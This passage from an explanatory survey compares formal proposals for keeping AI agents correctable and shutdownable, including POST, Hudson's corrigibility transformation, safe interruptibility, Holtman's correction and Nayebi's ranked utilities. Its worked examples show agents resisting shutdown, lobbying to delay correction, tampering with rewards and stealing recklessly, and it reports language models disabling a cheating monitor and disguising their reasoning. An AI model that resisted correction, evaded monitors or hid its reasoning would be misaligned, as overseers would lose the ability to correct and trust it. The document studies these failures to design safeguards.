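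The third theorem shows why the time and energy that interference takes won't reliably deter a patient agent, one that will accept less now to get more later. Besides the first assumption, transitivity and completeness, the theorem assumes that the agent cares only about its utility at each step and when the button is pressed. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that being shut down tomorrow is no better or worse for it than spending tomorrow discovering nothing. It then prefers discovering nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 facts today and being shut down tomorrow, so it will give up 50 facts today to avoid shutdown.

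The general proof compares a trajectory that continues with the same trajectory cut short by a press of the shutdown button. If continuing is at least as good, the agent would sacrifice something early to continue and gain more later. If the press is at least as good, the agent would sacrifice something early to cause the press and avoid losing more later. Completeness rules out any other case. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice, but an agent with no patience would be of little use.

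### Preferences only between equal lengths

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will prefer whichever one offers an extra dollar of salary, but someone who cannot rank the jobs may still have no preference after the raise. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap.

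Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent has many preferences between trajectories that last equally long before shutdown, but none between trajectories of different lengths. The fact-finder could still prefer five facts to four in a long trajectory, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train for this with a reward that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, which teaches it to choose between lengths at random.

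An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would not solve the problem. But Thornley argues that a competent agent in the outside world never faces such a simple choice, because it is never certain when it will be shut down. Whatever it does, every possible length of time before shutdown has some probability. Its behavior therefore depends on how it ranks lotteries that give those same lengths different probabilities.

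POST and three further conditions on how the agent compares lotteries imply that it has preferences only between lotteries containing the same trajectory lengths. A competent agent also won't give anything up to shift probability between things it has no preference among. Thornley compares this to a customer whose free ice cream flavour is decided by spinning a wheel. If the customer has no preference among the flavours, they won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. It follows that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different trajectory lengths, a property Thornley calls neutrality.

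In one example an agent wants paperclips, and its operators want to shut it down. Resisting costs one paperclip at the first step but raises the chance of surviving to make two more from 0.1 to 0.9:

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

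A maximiser resists shutdown because resisting scores 1.8 and allowing it scores 1.2. The neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. It allows shutdown because that is the better option at both lengths.

Neutrality decides nothing when one option is better for one length and worse for another, as most investments are. With transitivity, a weak independence condition and an expected-utility ranking within each length, Thornley derives a stronger rule. If u_l(X) is the expected utility of option X given that the trajectory has length l, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

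Σ_l u_l(X) > Σ_l u_l(Y).

The sum leaves out the probability of each length. Suppose one option earns a user $1 now, and another earns nothing now but $3 later if the agent is still running. Adding the earnings with early shutdown to those without it, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. Designers can adjust the weight of each length in training, for instance so that the agent acts as if early shutdown were unlikely.

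The agent therefore behaves as if it could not affect when it will be shut down, even if it correctly believes that it can. In the earlier example with values of 10 and 4, leaving the button alone scores 10 + 4 = 14. Preventing a press lowers each value by 1, so it scores 9 + 3 = 12. If preventing a press didn't lower either value, the two options would tie, as they did under the compensation formula. By the same reasoning, the agent won't give up any value to repair a broken button.

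### Can such an agent be competent?

A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that they expose an agent to exploitation. Suppose the fact-finder holds a long trajectory with five facts. It has no preference between this and a short trajectory with four, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the short trajectory and a long one with four facts, so it may swap again and end up with something worse than it started with. Thornley answers that the agent can also follow a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Critics respond that an agent with this rule has complete preferences over histories that include the options it rejected. Thornley accepts that the agent can always be described this way, but the description does not give it a reason to give anything up for a later shutdown. Under the stronger rule, the agent's preferences are also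 complete among lotteries containing the same trajectory lengths, and Thornley argues that a competent agent will only face choices among such lotteries once deployed.

The rule has another drawback. Because the agent conditions on the length of its trajectory, it can "manage the news", just as the agent with the compensation formula could. In Thornley's example, a coin toss determines whether the agent's prospects are good, and people are likely to shut it down early if they are. The agent can build a robot in advance that resists shutdown only when the prospects are good. More of the late-shutdown cases are then good ones, so its expected earnings in those cases rise from 2.5 to about 3.3. Its expected earnings given early shutdown stay at 2, so it builds the robot if the robot is free, but not if it costs 1. The break-even cost is about 0.42.

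Thornley expects few problems from this, since making such commitments takes resources and the way that takes the fewest will probably be easy to notice. But the example also shows that the agent violates the independence axiom, by which mixing the same third possibility into two options should not reverse their ranking. The agent might therefore gain by rewriting its own preferences. Thornley again answers that this would be difficult, take resources and probably be visible. The theorems don't guarantee these predictions about the agent's circumstances.

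Similarly, the guarantee against resistance applies only when the agent must give up something it values to resist. An agent might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. Thornley suggests installing several ways to shut the agent down. In a harder case, the agent treats surviving an act of resistance as evidence that it is powerful and can make ten paperclips later instead of two. Resisting then scores 0 + 10, against 1 + 3 for allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power. The agent would therefore put almost no effort into resisting, which in the worked example raises its chance of survival only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

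The agent may also be reckless. Suppose it can earn a user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 later if nobody shuts it down first. Honest work leaves a 99% chance of earning the $100, and theft a 1% chance. Honest work is worth $100 to the user on average and theft $3, but the agent steals because theft yields more if it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) and more if it isn't ($102 rather than $101). Thornley concedes this drawback but points out that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to give theft a lower value. This works for mistakes that people notice and can undo, but it helps less with a single act whose harm is permanent.

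### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem describes the wrong situation, and gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something unpleasant it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog's unconditional preference is to eat the thing, but its preference conditional on the command is to drop it. The theorem deals with unconditional preferences, because nobody in its setting has asked the agent to shut down before it chooses what to do about the shutdown button.

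Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step at which people may make a request, which can change what the agent believes. Suppose that after an urgent request the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that staying on will cause a catastrophe worth −100. U is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, while P is still worth 4. Causing a press yields 3.5, leaving the button alone 1.5 and preventing a press −0.5. The theorem still holds, but it now implies that the agent will seek shutdown. Thorstad permits this, although it violates Thornley's second condition.

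A request can also turn an agent's action into obedience or defiance. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes won't be indifferent between the two, even if everything afterwards is the same, so it violates the third assumption. Thorstad accepts that one could reply by assuming that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or cares little for them, but says that this assumption needs its own defence. Causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning is a much more extreme failure than not always doing what people want.

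The belief-based response depends on the agent treating the request as evidence about something it values, so it has the same problems as the off-switch game. A paperclip maximiser, for example, learns nothing about paperclips from its operators' alarm. The other response requires training to have produced a general respect for requests. Thorstad is more optimistic about this than Thornley. He criticises a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar for assuming that agents are equally likely to learn any reward function that fits their training. On that assumption, every reward function that favours shutdown in a new situation can have many equally likely variants that oppose it. Thorstad objects that training carries over to new cases, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

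Thorstad and Thornley also differ in what they want shown. Thorstad wants proponents of catastrophic risk to show that agents would resist shutdown even then, and finds that the theorem doesn't show it. Thornley wants assurance that an agent won't resist, and it isn't enough for him that the agent is likely to behave well.

Thorstad's last objection is that POST reduces performance too much. In one of the small grid games used to train such agents, an agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it first moves onto a button that extends the game. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects both coins. The POST agent chooses between the two lengths at random, and would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Thorstad compares it to a tax dodger who reasons that they will be better off keeping the money whether or not they are jailed, ignoring that paying the tax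 makes jail less likely. Cullen and colleagues report near-perfect usefulness in such games, but their measure compares the agent's result only with the best possible result for the game length it happened to get.

Thornley had already considered an objection of this form. Somebody who pays $10 to protect a parked car is right to do so because they would rather lose $10 than have the windscreen smashed. The POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer trajectory, so it makes no mistake by its own standards and isn't irrational. But its user may still prefer the longer trajectory and bears the loss when the agent doesn't pursue it.

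The loss is smaller if designers define trajectory length narrowly. Thornley counts only the arrival of a shutdown signal, so a neutral robot will still wait for traffic to pass before crossing a road, since a collision would reduce its utility without changing the length of its trajectory. The user still loses the agent's willingness to avoid conduct that would get it shut down, as in the example of theft. An agent with the conditional preference Thorstad describes could keep that willingness and still stop when asked, but its designers would have to show that it will respond to requests unlike any in its training.

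## Can a goal be rewritten so that it accepts changes?

Most of the definitions so far treat switching the agent off as the only correction. Designers may also want to change a running agent's goal, for instance because they specified it badly or have changed their minds. *Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, defines corrigibility for both cases. Hudson treats a shutdown as one kind of goal update, and a goal update as shutting down one agent and replacing it with another.

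A goal here consists of a reward function R, which scores each step, and a discount factor γ, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The agent's goal is part of the state of the world, so events can change it. The test for corrigibility compares the real world with an altered one, where updates still arrive but leave the old goal in place in some chosen set of situations. The goal is corrigible if, for every choice of situations, the agent's best actions are the same in both worlds.

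An ordinary goal fails this test. Suppose reaching a target is worth 10 to a robot, and its direct route crosses a tile where a shutdown request arrives half the time. The robot can first push a button that disables the requests, but the detour costs 1. If requests take effect, going straight is worth 5 and pushing the button is worth 9, so the robot pushes the button. If requests had no effect, going straight would be worth 10, so the robot would ignore the button. Its best action differs between the two cases because it has a reason to avoid being shut down.

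### The transformation step by step

Hudson's method turns a goal like this into a corrigible one in five steps:

1. Let the agent reject updates at no cost. Each action now has two parts: a base action, such as a move, and a decision to accept or reject any update that arrives during it.
2. For each base action, predict the total reward under the original goal if the agent takes that action, rejects any update and goes on pursuing the original goal.
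3. Pay the agent this predicted total as its reward for the base action, whether it accepts or rejects.
4. Add a bonus δ if it accepts.
5. Set the discount factor to zero, so that the agent considers only the reward for its present choice, and pay that reward after it has chosen but before it acts.

If Q(s, a, reject) is the prediction for base action a in state s, the new reward is

R_C(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, reject) + δ,

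R_C(s, a, reject) = Q(s, a, reject).

With a bonus of 0.5, the robot's four choices have these values:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept updates | 5 | 10.5 |
| Push the button first, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Push the button first, accept updates | 9 | 9.5 |

The robot now goes straight and accepts a shutdown if a request arrives. Short-sightedness alone would not have been enough. Without the ability to reject a request, the predicted totals would be 5 for going straight and 9 for pushing the button, so a robot rewarded by those predictions would still push it. When the robot can reject a request without losing reward, pushing the button only lowers its total by 1.

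In theory, the bonus can be any positive size. The agent receives it for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. This agent strictly prefers to accept, whereas the compensation formula required an exact amount and still left the agent indifferent.

The prediction also avoids the error that conditioning caused in the pump example, because the pump has still failed even if the agent rejects the operator's request. But the agent chooses its base actions as if no update will ever take effect, so it has no reason to prepare for one. Like the compensated agent, it won't give up anything to repair a broken button.

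### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson proves that the transformation makes every "basic" goal corrigible. A goal is basic if it places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. The new reward depends only on what would happen if the agent rejected updates, and the zero discount factor makes the agent ignore all later rewards. Keeping the old goal in place after an update changes neither the reward nor the discount factor, so the best actions are the same whether or not the update replaces the goal.

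The theorem also guarantees that, until the first update request, the transformed agent does as well by the original goal as the original agent would. This guarantee assumes that an action has the same consequences whatever goal led to it. The assumption fails if people can inspect the agent and treat it differently based on what they find. Hudson expects this to favour the transformed agent, because people will cooperate more readily with an agent they can correct.

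An agent that loses nothing by blocking updates is indifferent between blocking them and leaving them alone, so Hudson advises building the update channel so that the agent always loses something by disrupting it. An agent may also block updates as a side effect of an action it takes for other reasons, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

Hudson adds a penalty for any action that creates another agent without the same property, and makes it larger than any difference in reward the action could make. At the construction site in the earlier example, saving 0.1 on software that ignores shutdown would no longer be worthwhile. However, the proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson leaves a general definition of creating an agent to others and suggests that, for now, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That list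 might not cover the heavy machinery software in the example.

### Which updates count, and who decides

The definition protects only updates sent through designated channels. The developer, who sets the goal, presumably chooses these channels, and the definition takes that choice as given. An agent with a corrigible goal may therefore resist a correction that arrives another way, even from the right person. It will also accept a harmful update from anyone who gains access to a designated channel.

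Hudson recognises that corrigibility lets people change an agent's goal from one that benefits society to one that serves a few private interests. He therefore calls for care over which channels developers designate, who may use them and for what changes, and mentions voluntary commitments, regulation and oversight bodies as possible safeguards. The definition includes none of this, so proving that a goal is corrigible does not show that its updates will be good.

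### Experiments

Hudson's first experiment put a small neural network in a grid with two shutdown tiles on the way to a target. Each tile shut the agent down with probability 0.9, and each had a button that disabled it. Only one tile was a designated shutdown channel. The agent was meant to disable only the undesignated tile, then walk to the target and accept a shutdown from the designated one. Hudson trained five versions of the agent 64 times each. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of runs, about as often as a request could be expected. No other version exceeded 10%. An agent that Hudson hard-coded to accept requests disabled the designated channel in 63% of runs.

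Hard-coded acceptance caused a similar problem in the second experiment, where an agent collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. The hard-coded agent learned to avoid being seen. Where fruit was plentiful, it picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, compared with 7.8 for an ordinary agent that could refuse the update. The transformed agent picked fruit without regard to supervision and ended up updated in 98% of tests. A large reward for being updated worked nearly as well where fruit was plentiful, but where fruit was scarce it produced an update in only 74% of tests, compared with 95% for the transformation.

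A third experiment tested the idea on language models by changing only their instructions. Hudson gave three models 64 programming tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. He told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so in 73% of cases on average. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1%, and reduced attempts to disguise their reasoning from 17% to 0.1%.

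This result is weaker evidence than the grids provide. The new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the test partly measures whether they follow a direct instruction. Nearly all the disguised reasoning came from one model, Kimi-K2.5. The models also still cheated in 92% of cases, which is expected because the transformation preserves the original goal, including its faults.

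In the forum post *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson argues that training on transformed rewards consistently reinforces corrigible behaviour, whether or not the model pursues a goal in the strict sense. The grid experiments are consistent with this, but Hudson has not yet reported training a language model this way.

### Safe interruptibility

An older approach changes how an agent learns and leaves its goal unchanged. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, which nobody intended.

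Their remedy is to make the interruption look like the agent's own decision. When somebody presses the button, the agent follows a separate interruption policy, such as stopping all movement, with probability θ. Otherwise it follows its own policy. A policy is safely interruptible if, for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy, θ can rise towards 1 while the agent still learns the original task. More exactly, the value of the learned policy must approach that of the best policy for a world without interruptions, with both values measured from the situations the interrupted agent reaches.

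Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns from what happens next. In another of their examples, an agent can earn 1 at every step by moving back and forth between two places, or 0.9 by staying in the first. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward, so moving is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying is worth 1.8. Suppose interruptions in the second place force the agent, at least half the time, into an action that earns nothing.

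- Q-learning values an action by assuming that the agent will do the best thing it can next. It still values moving at 2 and keeps moving, so it is safely interruptible.
- Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the action that the agent really takes next, including a forced one. It values moving at no more than 1.75, so it learns to stay where nobody interrupts it.

A small change makes Sarsa safe. After an interruption, it learns from an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all algorithms can be fixed so easily, and mention methods that search directly for a good policy. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists both Sarsa and policy gradient, which is one of these methods, as unsafe without modification. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents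 learning at once.

The guarantee holds only if some presses of the button have no effect, because the agent has to explore places where people would otherwise always interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong also prove safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn any computable, deterministic environment. Their schedule for it is θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), where t is the number of steps so far. After a million steps, this agent still ignores about 7% of interruptions.

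Safe interruptibility also covers less than Hudson's definition. It assumes that the designers wrote the correct reward function, and it deals only with temporary interruptions, after which the agent returns to the same task. Hudson adds that the method works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. The agent also learns as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it doesn't prepare for interruptions it could foresee. Orseau and Armstrong think that a robot that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night may need a completely different solution.

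### Holtman's correction for changes of goal

Koen Holtman's approach, which builds on utility indifference, keeps the agent's long-term planning and gives the agent extra utility when its goal changes. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* uses the example of an agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car gives the agent 2 units of utility until people press a button to end petrol car production, and −2 afterwards. Each electric car always gives it 1. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby people to delay pressing the button.

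Before the press, ten petrol cars earn 20 per step. Afterwards, ten electric cars earn 10. Lobbying costs one petrol car, or 2, and in the standard simulation it delays the press by 0.6 of a step, which is worth about 0.6 × 10 = 6 before discounting. The agent therefore lobbies. Holtman removes the incentive with a one-time payment at the moment of the press:

f = V(normal goal) − V(new goal).

Here V is the future reward that the agent expects at that moment from continuing under each goal. As in Armstrong's 2015 scheme, the correction offsets the change in the agent's expected reward, so lobbying now gains it nothing and loses it a car. Holtman simulated both agents at five settings, in which each act of lobbying could shift the press by between 0.2 and 5 steps. The corrected agent never lobbied. The uncorrected one lobbied at every setting, and at the two highest, 2 and 5 steps, it delayed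 the press past the end of the run.

Holtman's model also lets events alter the agent's reward function. The agent usually protects that function, including the part that applies after the button is pressed, because a successor with different rewards would score lower on its current ones. But it will give up this protection if offered enough in return. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction. It refuses four cars, accepts six, and then starts lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it takes about 5,000 cars for the agent to accept. Holtman warns that a very large penalty could make an agent devote a lot of resources to protection against meteorites, or give in to threats that are barely credible.

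*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) extends this method from a single button to an input terminal through which people can repeatedly revise the agent's reward function. Hudson objects that this version restricts what the agent can model in much the same way as safe interruptibility does. The earlier paper does put the reward function inside the modelled world, but leaves the rest of the agent's machinery outside.

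### When flexible preferences help

All these constructions concern whether an agent has a reason to resist a change. Gao and Wolitzky (2026) instead use "corrigibility" in an economic model to mean the flexibility of an agent's preferences under training. An agent that is corrigible in Hudson's sense could accept every update and still change little if the training that produces those updates barely works.

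Flexibility helps the principal only if training carries better information than the agent's existing preferences do. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that a preference is a number and that the principal's loss is the square of its distance from the right value. The agent starts at a distance b. Training aims at the right value with a random error of variance v, and moves the agent a fraction k of the way to where it aims. The expected loss is

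(1 − k)²b² + k²v.

If the agent starts at a distance b = 4 from the principal's goal and v is 4, the principal's loss is 16 with a rigid agent (k = 0) and 4 with a fully flexible one (k = 1). If b is only 1, the loss is 1 with the rigid agent and still 4 with the flexible one. The best k is b²/(b² + v), which is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. A principal who has already got the goal nearly right therefore does worse by making the agent very flexible, unless the training is very accurate. If somebody else controls the training and aims it at a different value, flexibility moves the agent towards that person's goal.

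## Can ranked goals guarantee corrigibility?

Hudson's transformation and Holtman's correction each start with one goal and change its rewards. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (first released in July 2025 and revised for a workshop in January 2026) instead gives the agent five goals in order of priority, with deferring to the human first and the task last.

### The argument against a single reward

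Nayebi starts with an impossibility result. An agent maximises the discounted sum of a single reward in a world with three special features:

1. The agent can switch itself off, after which it earns 0 forever.
2. It can tamper with its reward, which replaces all its rewards from then on with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward.
3. There are catastrophic states that people consider bad but that the reward function scores as positive.

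Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1, tampering yields 3 at every step, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. The best total without tampering is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while the total from tampering is 30. The agent therefore tampers as soon as it can and abandons its intended goal. It also will not switch itself off while the value of continuing is above 0. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five requirements from Soares and colleagues across worlds of this kind.

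Much of this conclusion comes from the assumptions. Tampering benefits the agent only if it judges a plan by the rewards it will receive after tampering. Holtman's agents judge plans by their present reward function, so they usually protect it. The third assumption limits the result to reward functions that already assign the wrong values to catastrophes. Nobody in this world asks the agent to stop, so it isn't resisting anyone if it doesn't switch itself off.

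The result also doesn't depend on whether an agent has one reward or five. Nayebi's agent maximises a weighted sum of its five utilities, which is a single number at each step. If it could replace that sum with a constant more than twice as large as any sum it could otherwise earn, it would tamper too. The weights wouldn't prevent this, because an action that replaces the whole sum also replaces the weights. The workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* argues instead that the weights avoid the impossibility by keeping safety above the task. The result doesn't apply to the off-switch game, because no action in that game replaces the sum.

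A better reason for ranking goals is that it limits trade-offs. Developers who train a language model on human preferences usually combine obedience, honesty and usefulness into one learned score, so a large enough gain in usefulness can outweigh a loss of obedience. In a talk on *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi similarly objected to fixed penalties for resisting shutdown, because an unlimited task reward can always exceed them. With separate goals, designers can limit the task's weight and calculate whether it could ever outweigh the other goals.

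### The five utilities

The setting is one round of the partially observed off-switch game, with the addition that the assistant can send messages. As before, it can act at once, wait for the human's decision or switch itself off. Acting at once disables the switch. The assistant maximises

U_A = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

where each weight α is smaller than the one before it.

| Utility | What it measures | Range | Example weight |
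|---|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | −1 or +1 | 7 |
| U₂, access to the switch | Minus the change the assistant makes to the chance that the switch works | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every sentence it sends is true, −1 otherwise | −1 or +1 | 4 |
| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change it makes to a set of other measures | −1 to 0 | 3 |
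| U₅, task reward | How well the task goes for the human | −B to B | 1 |

Designers choose the other measures in U₄, which might include whether the power supply still works. In the workshop version, both U₂ and U₄ compare the result of the assistant's move with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

This comparison counts improvements as changes. Suppose the switch is broken in a longer interaction where the assistant chooses what to propose, so it could suggest a repair. A successful repair would lower U₂ from 0 to −1, which reduces the total by 5 with these weights. If B is 1, the task reward can offset at most 2 of that, so the assistant leaves the switch broken. Nayebi wants U₂ to preserve access to the switch, not maximise it, partly to discourage the assistant from accumulating options. But this means the assistant fails the informal criterion on repairs.

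One suggested measure for U₄ is whether the assistant's own utilities and weights stay the same. This discourages the assistant from rewriting its values or persuading people to rewrite them. But it also gives the assistant a reason to keep quiet about a mistake it discovers in its task reward, if telling people would lead them to correct it.

### Choosing the weights

Nayebi requires three gaps between the weights:

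α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅.

Here c_min is the smallest nonzero penalty that U₄ can give. If B is 1 and c_min is −1, so that every side effect receives the full penalty, the example weights satisfy all three conditions: 7 > 6.5, 4 > 2.5 and 3 > 2.

The first condition makes the assistant wait. It scores 14 more on deference by waiting than by acting or switching itself off, and loses at most 13 on the other goals (8 on truthfulness, 3 on impact and 2 on the task). The second condition makes truthfulness, worth 8, outweigh impact and the task, worth 5 together. The third makes the impact penalty of 3 outweigh the task, worth 2. The safety margins are the differences of 1, 3 and 1.

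Nayebi derives the single-step theorem from these conditions. Every optimal assistant waits, leaves the switch's chance of working unchanged, sends only true messages and has no measured impact. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can.

None of the conditions include the weight on U₂, because the proof assumes that an assistant that waits cannot affect the switch. But the human might approve an action that damages the switch, and U₂ would then fall even though the assistant waited. The proof also assumes that some true message always reduces the impact to zero, which may not hold when the task itself changes something in U₄.

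The part about truthfulness also assumes that the assistant knows which of its sentences are false. Suppose it is 90% sure that a backup has finished, and that saying so would raise its expected task reward by 1. The expected penalty for a false statement is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, which is less than the gain, so the assistant says that the backup has finished and is wrong one time in ten. The weights stop the assistant from saying something it knows is false to get a better task result, but they still let it take a small risk of saying something false.

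Small side effects make the weights harder to choose. If c_min is −0.01, α₄ must be more than 200 times α₅. The weights 304, 203, 202, 201 and 1 meet all the conditions, but the third margin is only 0.01. The workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* suggests rounding each impact up to the next multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.5, α₄ only has to be more than four times α₅. But a side effect of 0.01 then counts as much as one of 0.5, so the assistant has no reason to prefer the smaller one.

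### How much deference does the theorem derive?

The assistant defers because U₁ rewards it for deferring. The proof shows that this reward exceeds everything else at stake, so the assistant will ask, but it doesn't show why an agent with some other goal would want to. The theorem also assumes that asking gives the human control. If the human replies "off", the rules of the game shut the assistant down and leave it no further move with which to resist, whereas a real assistant could ask for permission and then carry on after a refusal.

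Rewarding the assistant for asking the human still has an advantage over a fixed reward for shutting down. U₁ has the same value whatever the human answers, so within a single round it gives the assistant no reason to provoke or avoid a shutdown. Hudson's bonus for accepting updates works in a similar way.

The reward also makes the agent defer regardless of how well the human chooses or what each of them knows. *The Oversight Game* observes that the scheme doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about human preferences. In Garber and colleagues' example of deleting files, the best assistant ran legacy code without asking and earned an average of 1.75. Nayebi's assistant would always ask, which yields 1 if it says nothing about the code. If it can tell the human which type of code it has, asking yields 2, because the human can then refuse both harmful combinations. Whether deference lowers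 the payoff here depends on how well the two can communicate.

Asking a human for approval does not ensure a good result, because the assistant will carry out a harmful plan if a careless human approves it. To prove net benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the human is vigilant and that shutdown is harmless.

### Errors in learning and planning

A real agent would have to learn its utilities from data, and it might not find the best policy. Nayebi therefore allows for two errors. The model error is the largest difference between the learned and true total utility across all situations. The planning error is how far the agent's expected true utility falls short of the best possible.

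Replacing an unapproved action with waiting raises the true utility by at least the first margin. An agent whose shortfall is small therefore can't take unapproved actions often. The same reasoning limits false statements and harmful side effects. Adding the three limits gives

P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the margins. With margins of 1, 3 and 1, the first factor is 7/3. If both errors are 0.01, the failure probability is at most 7/3 × 0.05, or about 12%. Even with perfect planning, the bound provides no assurance once the model error reaches about 0.11, although total utility in this example can range from −20 to 12.

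The abstract of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes the utilities as learned to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a limit on the error in every situation. An estimate that is wrong by 10 in one case out of 10,000 and correct in the rest has a mean-squared error of 0.01, yet an error of 10 is nearly a hundred times too big for the bound to be useful. Rare errors matter because an agent that maximises a learned score has a reason to seek out the cases where the score is too high.

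Requiring a small planning error is also demanding. Nayebi measures the error against the true utilities, so an agent that meets the requirement must already come close to maximising what its designers intended. Showing that a trained agent does this is much of the problem that designers hoped the theorem would solve.

### Many steps and created agents

The extended game has many rounds, and the assistant can create other agents. A policy is corrigible in this game if, in every round before shutdown:

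- either party can shut the assistant down;
- the assistant neither interferes with the switch nor raises the expected loss of human control above what doing nothing would bring;
- every agent it creates meets the same conditions;
- and, within these limits, it maximises the task reward.

Nayebi defines the action of creating an agent so that each new agent inherits the five utilities and their weights. This meets Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement by assumption. In the construction example, the software for the heavy machinery would inherit the utilities and weights only if writing it counted as creating an agent. An attacker could also overwrite the inherited values, and no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever break the conditions.

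Later rounds create a new difficulty, because the assistant may accept a penalty now for the sake of future rewards. The theorem therefore requires each margin to exceed

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. With the example weights the sum is 20 and the smallest margin is 1, so γ has to be below 1/41. A reward one step away then counts for less than 2.5% of the same reward now. An assistant this short-sighted would struggle with any task that takes planning. Hudson's agent is short-sighted too, but its reward already contains a long-term prediction.

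Changing the weights helps only a little, because no choice of weights can meet the requirement once γ reaches 1/9. The third margin is always smaller than α₄, while the first four weights together exceed 4α₄. Nayebi puts the limit on γ at 1/3 when c_min is −1, and suggests capping rewards when γ is above that. Capping the task reward doesn't raise the 1/9 limit, because that limit comes from the safety weights.

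The reward that makes an assistant defer in a single round gives a patient assistant a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose the human has decided to shut the assistant down as soon as it asks for approval, and that acting at once would disable the switch for good. By acting, the assistant loses at most 24 (14 on deference, 5 on the switch, 3 on impact and 2 on the task). But if it keeps running, it can earn 7 for waiting in every later round. With γ = 0.9, those later rewards are worth 7 × 0.9/0.1 = 63, which is more than 24, so it disables the switch.

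The error bound also weakens rapidly over time. It grows in proportion to the errors, but the weight of an error rises by a factor of 1/γ with each round. With the example weights and γ = 0.02, the failure probability over three rounds is at most about 29,000 times the combined error. The separate bound on loss of control is weak too. It uses a measure of lost control that runs from 0 to 1, and over 100 rounds with no failures, it guarantees only that the chance of this measure ever exceeding 0.9 is at most 99.6%. For net benefit over many rounds, the theorem requires the worst expected task reward to equal the highest possible one, and even then it allows no error.

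### Large weights or absolute priority?

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that no finite weight is enough to guarantee corrigibility. They first show that the value of shutting down must depend on the human's instruction, since any fixed value has the problem that Soares and colleagues found with fixed shutdown rewards.

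Benavoli and colleagues then give the instruction absolute priority. The agent first compares its options by whether they respect the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. It is also non-Archimedean, meaning that no number of small task gains can add up to the value of obeying an instruction. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that developers' instructions to a language model could take priority over users' in the same way.

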